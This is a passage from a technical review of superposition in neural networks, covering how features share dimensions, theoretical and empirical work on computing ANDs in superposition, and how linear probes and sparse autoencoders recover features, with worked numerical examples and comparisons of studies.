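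One study of language models' output weights concludes that the models operate under strong superposition. This is hard to dispute for the output weights, because more than 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions. But the study didn't measure the intermediate layers, so it doesn't show that they hold more features than dimensions. The overlaps between token directions are also weak evidence that training arranged those directions carefully, since random directions would overlap about as much.

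The link to loss is more interesting but less certain. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues accept that processing in those layers also contributes to the loss. They suggest that this contribution may shrink at a similar rate to the one from superposition, which would make the two hard to separate. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its size fixed, as they did in the toy model.

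*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea from model size to training time. In its simplified model, superposition mixes features, so the model tends to learn them at similar speeds instead of one after another.

Shi and colleagues review more evidence from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their crosstalk adds up in one readout. In a small synthetic classifier, attacks stopped working when the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The evidence from image transformers was less direct. Successful attacks on them resembled the pattern of overlaps more closely when the researchers narrowed a layer.

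Elhage and colleagues expected early on that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because these models run only some blocks of neurons for each token and so can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, so it remains open.

### Are features single directions?

The toy model assumes that each feature is one number along one direction and that overlap between directions is mostly a nuisance. Research from 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions.

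Overlap can be useful when features are related. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trains toy models on features that tend to occur together and finds that crosstalk between them can strengthen the right signal. The resulting directions form clusters and circles like those in real language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that models use overlap to encode relations between meanings, based on a fairly small set of human-rated features.

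It can be hard to tell whether features overlap because the overlap is useful or because the network lacks room. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" stored in three dimensions, with the hand-game features in one subspace and the coin features in another at right angles to it. The paper treats this structure as meaningful because features that belong together share a subspace. But Elhage and colleagues' network also arranges five features as a triangle and a perpendicular opposite pair, even when they are unrelated, so the shape alone doesn't show why features share a subspace.

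Other features need more than one direction. A point on a sphere, for example, needs three coordinates that depend on each other. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in open models with around 100 billion parameters and found one in most of them. In the better cases, they predicted the positions of objects left out of the fitting with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees.

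A linear readout may be able to recover a feature even if its values lie along a curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports this for quantities such as the depth of nested brackets and the column number in a table, in every task and model tested. For these two quantities, more than 90% of the variation lay along one direction in the middle and later layers, so a single direction is a good approximation there.

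Models also seem to use these curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) moved activation vectors gradually from one typical value of a concept to another. The model's answers changed smoothly when it had to describe a temperature or name a colour.

These findings don't rule out superposition, because a vector can be a sum of curved parts. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent the average and spread of a distribution, and proposes that each adds its own curved part to the total, in its own subspace. Features like these are closer to multiplexed inputs than the toy model's features are, because each part of the sum is a vector rather than one number.

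Features are harder to count when they lie along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how a language model decides where to break a line of text, finds that many separate features and one continuous curve can sometimes describe the same thing. If twelve such features divide up a curve in three dimensions, we could say that the model stores twelve features in three dimensions, or that it stores one quantity in more dimensions than it needs.

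## How much can a network compute on superposed features?

In theory, a layer can compute many more functions of superposed features than it has neurons, though far fewer than the number of features it can store. Small networks sometimes learn to do this, depending on the task and on how the training objective measures error.

Suppose an activation vector stores two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A linear readout can return either feature or a weighted sum of the two, but it can't return "x₁ AND x₂", which is 1 only when both are 1. To return 0 when only one feature is active, the readout has to give each feature a weight of 0, and then it also returns 0 when both are active. A neuron can compute the AND because it has a nonlinearity. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

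Researchers usually say a network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Menet and colleagues use the same phrase for processing whole inputs that have been mixed together.

### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues extended their toy model from storage to computation by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it exactly takes two neurons per feature. A network trained with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

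The researchers then gave the network 100 features but only 40 neurons, which is enough to compute exact answers for 20 features. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature. When features were rare enough, neurons handled multiple features, and the network represented more features than it had neurons.

Some neurons gave their features unequal weights. In one simplified example, a neuron receives features a and b with weights of 2 and −½, and contributes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If b is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for b and adds only ¼ to the output for a. If a is 1, the output for a is also correct, but the output for b is 4 instead of 0. A second neuron corrects this error by pushing b's output below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

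This experiment required little accuracy on most features. Each feature had 80% of the importance of the one before, so the features after the first 20 together had only about 1% of the total importance. Elhage and colleagues also couldn't measure how much the network gained from superposition, because making features rarer changes the task, so losses at different levels of rarity can't be compared.

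### Twenty-one ANDs from seven neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or about 500 billion for a million features. Instead, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and outputs a positive number when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two features, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

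A case with seven features and seven neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its subsets are chosen by design instead of at random, so that every pair of features appears together in exactly two neurons.

| Neuron | Features it receives |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 |

Each neuron adds up its four features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active. Neurons F and G each output 1, and the others output 0 because they receive at most one active feature. The readout for the AND of 1 and 2 is the average of F and G, which is 1. Ten other pairs use only one of F and G, so their readouts are ½, and the remaining ten are 0. A later layer that counts any readout above ¾ as a yes gets all 21 ANDs right, whichever two features are active.

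The design fails when three features are active. With features 1, 2 and 5 active, F outputs 2 and E outputs 0. The readout for features 1 and 6 is the average of E and F, which is 1, although feature 6 is inactive.

Hänni and colleagues require each readout to be within a small error ε of the right answer without applying a threshold, so the ½s above would be too large. They use many neurons for each pair, few of which also receive any given third feature. In a layer of d neurons, each neuron receives each feature with probability p = log²m/√d. On average, p²d = log⁴m neurons then receive both features of a pair, and only a fraction p of those also receive a particular third feature. Widening the layer makes p smaller, which reduces the crosstalk. Hänni and colleagues prove that about log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough when the number of active features has a fixed limit and m is large.

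This bound grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it may save neurons only at enormous sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸m is about 25 billion if the logarithm has base 2. An error limit of 0.1 raises this to 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as it would take to give each AND its own neuron. The proof's constants may be much larger than necessary, but the proof doesn't show a saving at realistic widths.

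### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far, each feature has reached the layer as a separate number. In a language model, the features would usually arrive as a sum of overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues handle this by building an approximate linear readout of the features into the layer's weights. Each neuron then picks up some crosstalk from the readout of every feature in its subset, even when that feature is inactive.

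According to the abstract, a network needs about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, ignoring powers of log m. The single-layer theorem requires fewer, about √m/ε², where ε is the error limit. Both figures assume a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, before accounting for the logarithmic factors and the error limit.

The larger figure appears in the theorem for circuits with many steps, where errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer. To stop this, Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. Each neuron in it combines about m/√d features, and the estimate of each feature is off by about 1/√d. Since these errors have random signs, their sum is typically about

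√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5)

The layer rounds the result to a whole number, which removes the error only if the error is less than 1/3. So m can't be much larger than d^1.5.

This result also requires that few features are active at each step of the circuit, and it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less certain than the results for one layer.

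### Random weights can already compute ANDs

The neurons don't have to receive specially designed subsets. For example, four neurons without biases could receive x₁ and x₂ with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If both features are active, the first neuron outputs 2 and the others 0. If only x₁ is active, the first two output 1 and the others 0. Adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting the other two outputs and halving the result gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, as an AND should.

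A wide layer with random weights contains many neurons of all four kinds for any pair of features. Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer makes every pairwise AND readable with an error of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

### Upper and lower limits

Adler and Shavit prove a limit on computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They count the different tasks that a network must be able to perform when given different weights. For example, each task can be to rearrange the features into a particular order. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A network that can produce any of these orders must hold at least that much information in its weights. At 8 bits per weight, this takes about 2.3 million weights, or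 one square weight matrix for a layer of about 1,520 neurons.

The same argument applies to computing a chosen list of ANDs. For these families of tasks, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whatever nonlinearity they use. Adler and Shavit prove a similar limit for networks that are allowed some errors. As we saw earlier, storing features can take exponentially fewer neurons than computing them.

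They also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any m′ chosen ANDs exactly with about √m′ × log m′ neurons if only a few inputs are active. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so copies can run one after another.

The lower limit applies to the hardest tasks in each family. One of the million-feature tasks is to leave all the features in their original order, which takes almost no information to specify. Computing all pairwise ANDs also avoids the limit, because there is only one such task. But a later layer that uses particular ANDs still has to encode which ones in its weights.

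*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how wide the stored vector must be if every AND has its own readout neuron, for random feature directions and random sets of active features. Each neuron adds its readouts of two features and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The table shows the widths the paper's formulas give for 20 active features out of a million.

| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
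|---|---|---|
| The average number of errors approaches zero | 5,400 | 3,400 |
| All ANDs are almost always right | 4,700 | 3,200 |

The best threshold is closer to 2 because a higher threshold reduces errors in the much larger group of pairs with exactly one active feature. There are about 20 million of these pairs, and only 190 with two active features. The first requirement needs more width because errors come in bursts. If crosstalk makes one feature's readout unusually high, many ANDs that include it can fail together, and a few such cases can raise the average number of errors. The formulas are approximations for large numbers of features, but exact simulations agreed with the theory for pairwise ANDs.

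A vector of about 3,200 numbers can therefore hold enough information to read out 500 billion ANDs. Reading them out would still take 500 billion neurons, so this doesn't reduce the amount of computation needed.

### Reading codes from the weights

Researchers might be able to identify such circuits without running the network. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes looking for patterns in the signs of the weights. The paper calls the neurons that compute a feature its "feature channel", a different sense of "channel" from the one in multiplexing.

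In their introductory example, neurons 4 and 10 both compute x₃ AND x₆. Each has a weight of 1 for both inputs and a bias of −1. These two neurons are the code for that AND. Other ANDs have their own codes, which may share a neuron with it. A reader can find the code in the table of weights by looking for the rows where the columns for x₃ and x₆ are both positive.

Adler and colleagues found codes like this in small networks trained on logical formulas, such as several ANDs joined by ORs. In the simpler cases, they recovered the whole computation from the weights. The codes formed gradually during training and appeared much more often than chance would explain. When formulas became too long for the codes to fit, accuracy fell sharply, and the networks didn't seem to learn another method.

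Most of these networks had one hidden layer and received each input separately. In a deeper network, the columns of a weight table correspond to neurons in the previous layer instead of features, so the signs of the weights no longer show directly which features a neuron combines. Adler and colleagues suggest treating each weight table as the product of two tables, one that decodes the previous layer's features and one that gives them new codes. They had made only preliminary progress on separating these two tables.

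### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a test called compressed computation. They trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. The network's loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026), a reanalysis first presented in 2025, traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The network places its features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection carries the resulting vector past the neurons to the output. The directions overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each active feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling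 some of this leakage, without computing any extra ReLUs.

To test this explanation, Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task as ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix representing the leakage. When they set M to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that ignores half the features. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they removed the leakage and continued training. When M was random, the advantage grew as its entries got larger, until they reached about 0.03. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs, and Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the network's weights. Still, removing M directly tests whether the advantage depends on it, and the result is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

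The same task does lead to computation in superposition under a different training objective. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one feature exactly right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.13 for the second, so squaring favours ignoring a feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favours spreading the error.

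When trained to minimize squared error, the network computed 50 functions and ignored the other 50. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature had a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. To test whether these codes identified the features, the researchers copied the values that one feature produced on its own neurons onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output was then the second feature's.

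Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rebuilt the network using its codes and only three adjustable numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half the features. Their explanation of the network is therefore quite complete, although its outputs were only about 81% as large as they should have been. They compare their work with that of Gibson (2026), who found similar codes in a network trained to identify which inputs are active.

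These results settle much of the dispute about the toy network, but not about language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got similar results when they trained on any power of the error they tried above 2, but not when they trained on squared error. Language models train on the probability they give to the next token, and nobody has shown whether that objective is more like squared error or the higher powers.

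Training can also produce circuits that look very different from these small codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even in layers wide enough to give each AND its own neuron. Each neuron's input weights took two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For each AND, the readout compared neurons whose weights for the two inputs had the same sign with neurons whose weights had opposite signs, as in the four-neuron example above.

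Newgas estimates, using several approximations, that this dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse design when few inputs are active, because each AND averages over all the neurons. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many neurons. When Newgas fixed the first layer's weights at random values, the readout followed a similar pattern, so the ability to compute ANDs may come largely from random weights instead of a learned code.

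The evidence from language models is indirect. If a model corrects errors between steps of a computation, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues mention follow-up work that found this in GPT-2, but call it weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that large language models correct errors in particular features. Error correction would make long computations in superposition more plausible, but a model could also correct errors in features that don't overlap.

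### Reconstructing a circuit from its neurons

In the seven-neuron example, neuron F is polysemantic because it responds to six different pairs of features. Deleting F reduces the readout of each pair's AND from 1 to ½ when both features are active. The later weights compute the AND of features 1 and 2 by averaging F and G, so we can't identify it from either neuron alone.

Testing neurons one at a time becomes less informative as more neurons encode each feature. If 100 neurons contribute equally to an AND, deleting one changes the readout by only 1% and also slightly changes many other ANDs. Many circuit-finding methods look for a small set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. Newgas points out that a dense circuit has no such set, even if the function it computes is simple.

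Testing whether a function is readable has the opposite problem, because it can find functions that the model doesn't use. If random weights make all pairwise ANDs readable, a readout that detects one doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks (2024) was able to read out arbitrary XORs of features in language models (an XOR is 1 when exactly one of two features is active). To show that a model uses a function, researchers have to change the whole pattern that represents it and check whether later computation changes accordingly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had already worked out which neurons belonged to each code, so they could do this by moving values between codes.

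Another approach divides up the weights instead of the neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weight matrices into components, each of which can involve many neurons. Its tests included the original compressed-computation network, where the researchers expected one component of the input weights for each of the 100 functions. The reanalysis by Bhagat and colleagues makes that network a questionable test of whether the method can recover superposed computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network for such tests, since they know much more about how it works.

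## How can features be read out when their codes are unknown?

Without the codes, researchers can recover signals from a sum only by assuming something about the signals. Linear probes rely on labels, and sparse autoencoders rely on few features being active at once. Probes usually recover labelled features well. Sparse autoencoders find many directions that people can interpret, but in tests where the true features are known, they sometimes miss most of them. Even a correctly recovered feature may not affect the network's answer.

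### One sum, endless explanations

In the earlier four-entry example, the two coded signals add up to (3, −4, −1, −5). A reader who has the first code can unbind this sum to get (3, −4, 1, 5), which is the first signal plus crosstalk. A reader who has only the sum could take any vector as the first part, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), and call the remainder, (2, −5, −2, −6), the second.

More sums don't solve the problem. Suppose every activation vector is x₁ times the direction (1, 0) plus x₂ times the direction (0.5, 0.87), and the values x₁ and x₂ change from input to input. The same vectors are also x₁ + 0.5x₂ times (1, 0) plus 0.87x₂ times (0, 1). Both descriptions fit every vector perfectly. In general, if W is the table of directions and x the list of values, then for any matrix R with an inverse,

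Wx = (WR)(R⁻¹x)

so the directions WR with the values R⁻¹x explain the data equally well.

Labels resolve the ambiguity by giving the true value of x₁ for some of the vectors. Sparsity also resolves it if x₁ and x₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, because most of the nonzero vectors then lie on one of two lines, and a plot would show their directions, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Statistical independence can also be enough if there are no more signals than dimensions and the signals' values don't follow bell curves. Superposition doesn't meet the first condition because it involves more signals than dimensions.

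### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a labelled property from activation vectors. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in French, it calculates

probability of yes = σ(w · h + c)

where h is the activation vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers run the network on labelled texts, collect the activation vectors, and adjust w and c until the predictions match the labels. The network itself doesn't change.

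In the example with two directions, a linear readout trained to predict x₁ would learn w = (1, −0.58), the tilted direction from the first section. Training it requires labels for x₁ but neither feature's code. This direction is for reading x₁, but the network stores x₁ along (1, 0). To estimate the storage direction, researchers can subtract the average activation vector of inputs without the feature from the average of inputs with it. This works if the other features are equally common in both groups.

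The demultiplexer in DataMUX is a more powerful readout of the same kind, because it was trained on the right answer for each channel. With an ordinary language model, someone has to think of a property and collect labels before training a probe to detect it. The probe may also learn something that is only correlated with the property, such as accented letters in French text.

### Sparse autoencoders

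A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of latents, f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

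ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, with length one. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of all latents)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second, with a strength of λ, penalises active latents.

We can see what the penalty does using the three colour directions from the first section: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose each input activates one colour with a value of 2, and we compare two possible lists of learned directions. List A contains the true directions, and List B contains the directions halfway between them: (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87).

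For the activation vector (2, 0), list A needs one latent with a value of 2. List B needs two latents, each with a value of 2, because 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 2 × (0.5, −0.87) is also (2, 0). Both lists rebuild the vector perfectly, so the error term is zero for both. With λ = 0.1, list A has a loss of 0.2 and list B has a loss of 0.4, so training favours the true directions.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate every signal slightly. With list A, for example, the loss is lowest when the latent is 1.95 instead of 2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to rebuild the vector from the first part of the list alone, which encourages general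 features to come first.

### Signals that are always present

In the same example, the method fails if every input activates two of the three colours, each with a value of 2. Red and green together then give 2 × (0.5, 0.87), which takes one latent in list B but two in list A. List B now has the lower loss, so training would produce its directions, which are wrong because each stands for a pair of colours.

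Multiplexed inputs cause this kind of problem because every channel always carries an input. No activation vector shows one input alone, and minimizing the number of active directions doesn't favor splitting the sum into its separate inputs. The 600,000 pairs of sentence and token counted earlier do give a sparse description of the first layer, but the autoencoder would need a latent for each pair, and later layers may be less sparse.

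Feature directions can provably be recovered under some conditions. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two different combinations of up to k features give the same vector. Then, with enough varied examples of every combination, only one list of directions can explain the data with k features per vector, apart from differences in order, sign and length. But 3,200 features with 20 active at a time have more than 10⁵¹ combinations, so collecting examples of them all is impractical. Other theorems need far fewer examples but make stronger assumptions, such as that features become active independently.

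Shi and colleagues review results on when sparse autoencoders recover the true features. One result guarantees recovery for a modified autoencoder if the activations follow a specified model. Another shows that even the best solutions recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Nobody knows whether a language model's activations meet such conditions.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

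Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders after trying to build networks without superposition by forcing neurons to be active less often. The neurons stayed polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the network has one on/off neuron. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it responds to the first two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

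The researchers then studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They judged its typical latent interpretable, and showed that several latents had specific effects on the transformer's output and didn't correspond to any neuron.

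Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder, with one linear step and a ReLU, because it has about the same power as a layer of the network. Finding the sparsest combination of known directions exactly is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Classic methods approximate it by searching step by step, but the researchers worried that such a search could recover features that the network's own layers can't access.

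Researchers soon scaled the method up. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and Anthropic trained 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. These numbers measure the size of the autoencoders and are weak evidence of how many features the models have. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a simple measure of success and found none that satisfied them, and the lack of one has since become more pressing.

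### Tests with known features

The most direct test is to build activation vectors from known directions and check whether an autoencoder recovers those directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this as a preliminary check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They recovered the directions almost perfectly, as long as the penalty was in the right range and the autoencoder had enough latents.

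Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder version and got much worse results. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, every design found mainly the common ones.

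Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the data more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*. Many of their features form trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its closest true feature. This score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of active cases detected.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active on average | Result |
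|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 512 | 256 | about 5 | near-perfect recovery at the best settings |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 99.9% recovered with TopK, almost none with the others |
| Korznikov and colleagues, common and rare features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 43% recovered with TopK, 7–9% with the others |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | F1 of about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, 0.97 for probes |

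Crosstalk explains some of the difference between the first two rows. With 20 equally strong features in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.44 times the signal. About 40 absent features would then score higher than a typical active one, so simple inner products couldn't identify the active features even if all 3,200 codes were known. The compressed-sensing formula from the section on features, k × log(n/k), gives about 101 dimensions, and this setting has 100. Autoencoders may do better on easier problems, but the success of TopK shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions when all features were equally common.

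In the test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the autoencoders had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they couldn't give every feature its own latent. The researchers argue that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. The probes had a large advantage, because each learned from the true labels of a single feature. But their F1 score of 0.97 shows that the activations contained nearly all the information needed to detect the 4,096 most common features.

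In both studies, good reconstruction did not reliably indicate that an autoencoder had recovered the true features. In SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These autoencoders pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A stronger search apparently gives an autoencoder more ways to reconstruct an activation from directions that don't match the true features.

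Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six common measures of autoencoder quality. Two of them score an autoencoder by what happens when researchers delete selected latents. These scores could get worse as training continued, and one was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. The most reliable measure, a probing test with 113 datasets, still distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders.

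All these vectors are synthetic. The nearest equivalent in a language model comes from a task in which GPT-2 has to work out who receives an object in a sentence. Earlier research had identified the properties that matter for this task, so Makelov and colleagues could use labels to build a list of directions. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders trained on text from the task nearly matched these directions on three causal tests, while autoencoders trained on general text did worse on all three. But the general autoencoders were tuned less, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

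### Probes against sparse autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders separate a model's real features, their latents should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and checking whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents that differed most between the two classes and compared it with an ordinary probe trained directly on the activations.

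To imitate someone who can try several methods, researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no average improvement when data was scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. With incorrect training labels, ordinary logistic regression did at least as well as the autoencoder probes. It also usually did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language.

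This is strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect properties that someone can already label. It doesn't test whether they can find properties that nobody thought to look for, which is their main attraction. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few successes of this kind from 2024, such as finding and removing a bias in a classifier and identifying unwanted features in a model of human preferences. They note that each of these studies examined a single example, with baselines of varying quality.

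Sparse autoencoder latents can also describe circuits more compactly than neurons can. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, about 100 latents accounted for most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and reproduced much less of the behaviour. The researchers also had to keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild, because removing it severely disrupted the model.

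Another way to get better results is to train autoencoders on text from a single domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained this way explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones. Such an autoencoder can use all its latents for features that are common in that domain, although better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it has found the right features.

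### The unexplained part

Autoencoders can seem to explain much more of an activation vector than they do. Language models often have massive activations, huge values in a few entries at a few tokens, which can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly can score well while doing much worse on everything else.

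The autoencoders for GPT-2 explained 99.6% of the total variance. Only 3% of the variance lies outside the main direction, so the unexplained 0.4% is about 13% of the variance there. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

This missing part isn't just noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the error vector with a linear function of the original activation. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same pieces of text as smaller ones, so adding latents may not be enough to remove the error.

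The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights, and report that just 30% of the features appeared in different runs. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful description of the activations rather than the one true list of features.

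Surprisingly, the latents that seemed most important were the least consistent across runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They traced this to the direction with most of the variance. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from one latent aligned with it, or from several latents whose components in other directions cancel out. Lists A and B in the colour example illustrate these two options. Training a TopK autoencoder doesn't penalise large latents, so it doesn't favour the simpler solution when both stay within the limit on active latents.

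Adding a small size penalty raised the share of matching top latents in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked well in the affected models. But only 44–68% of all latents matched between runs, even after this correction. Massive activations therefore explain why the top latents changed between runs, but not most of the remaining disagreement.

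### Following parts through the layers

Newer methods try to explain what the network does with its activations as well as what they contain. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a feed-forward layer from its input through a sparse list of latents. The direct effect of one latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value times the inner product of its output direction with the later latent's input weights, so most of the connection can be read from the weights. Shi and colleagues caution that this describes the replacement network, in which transcoders stand in for the feed-forward layers, and that this network may differ from the original. They also note that published comparisons conflict on whether transcoders fit better than ordinary autoencoders.

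End-to-end autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector, so they don't waste latents on variation that doesn't affect that output. In one case, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents around a direction with high variance, while an end-to-end version used two. Changing that direction hardly affected the model's output after the first token.

*DePass*, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), needs no training. It starts with an activation vector that the researcher has divided into parts, such as one for each input word, and follows each part through the remaining layers. The parts would normally affect each other through attention scores and nonlinearities, so DePass runs the model once, records the attention weights and neuron values, and keeps them fixed. Attention then only takes weighted sums, so it can act on each part separately.

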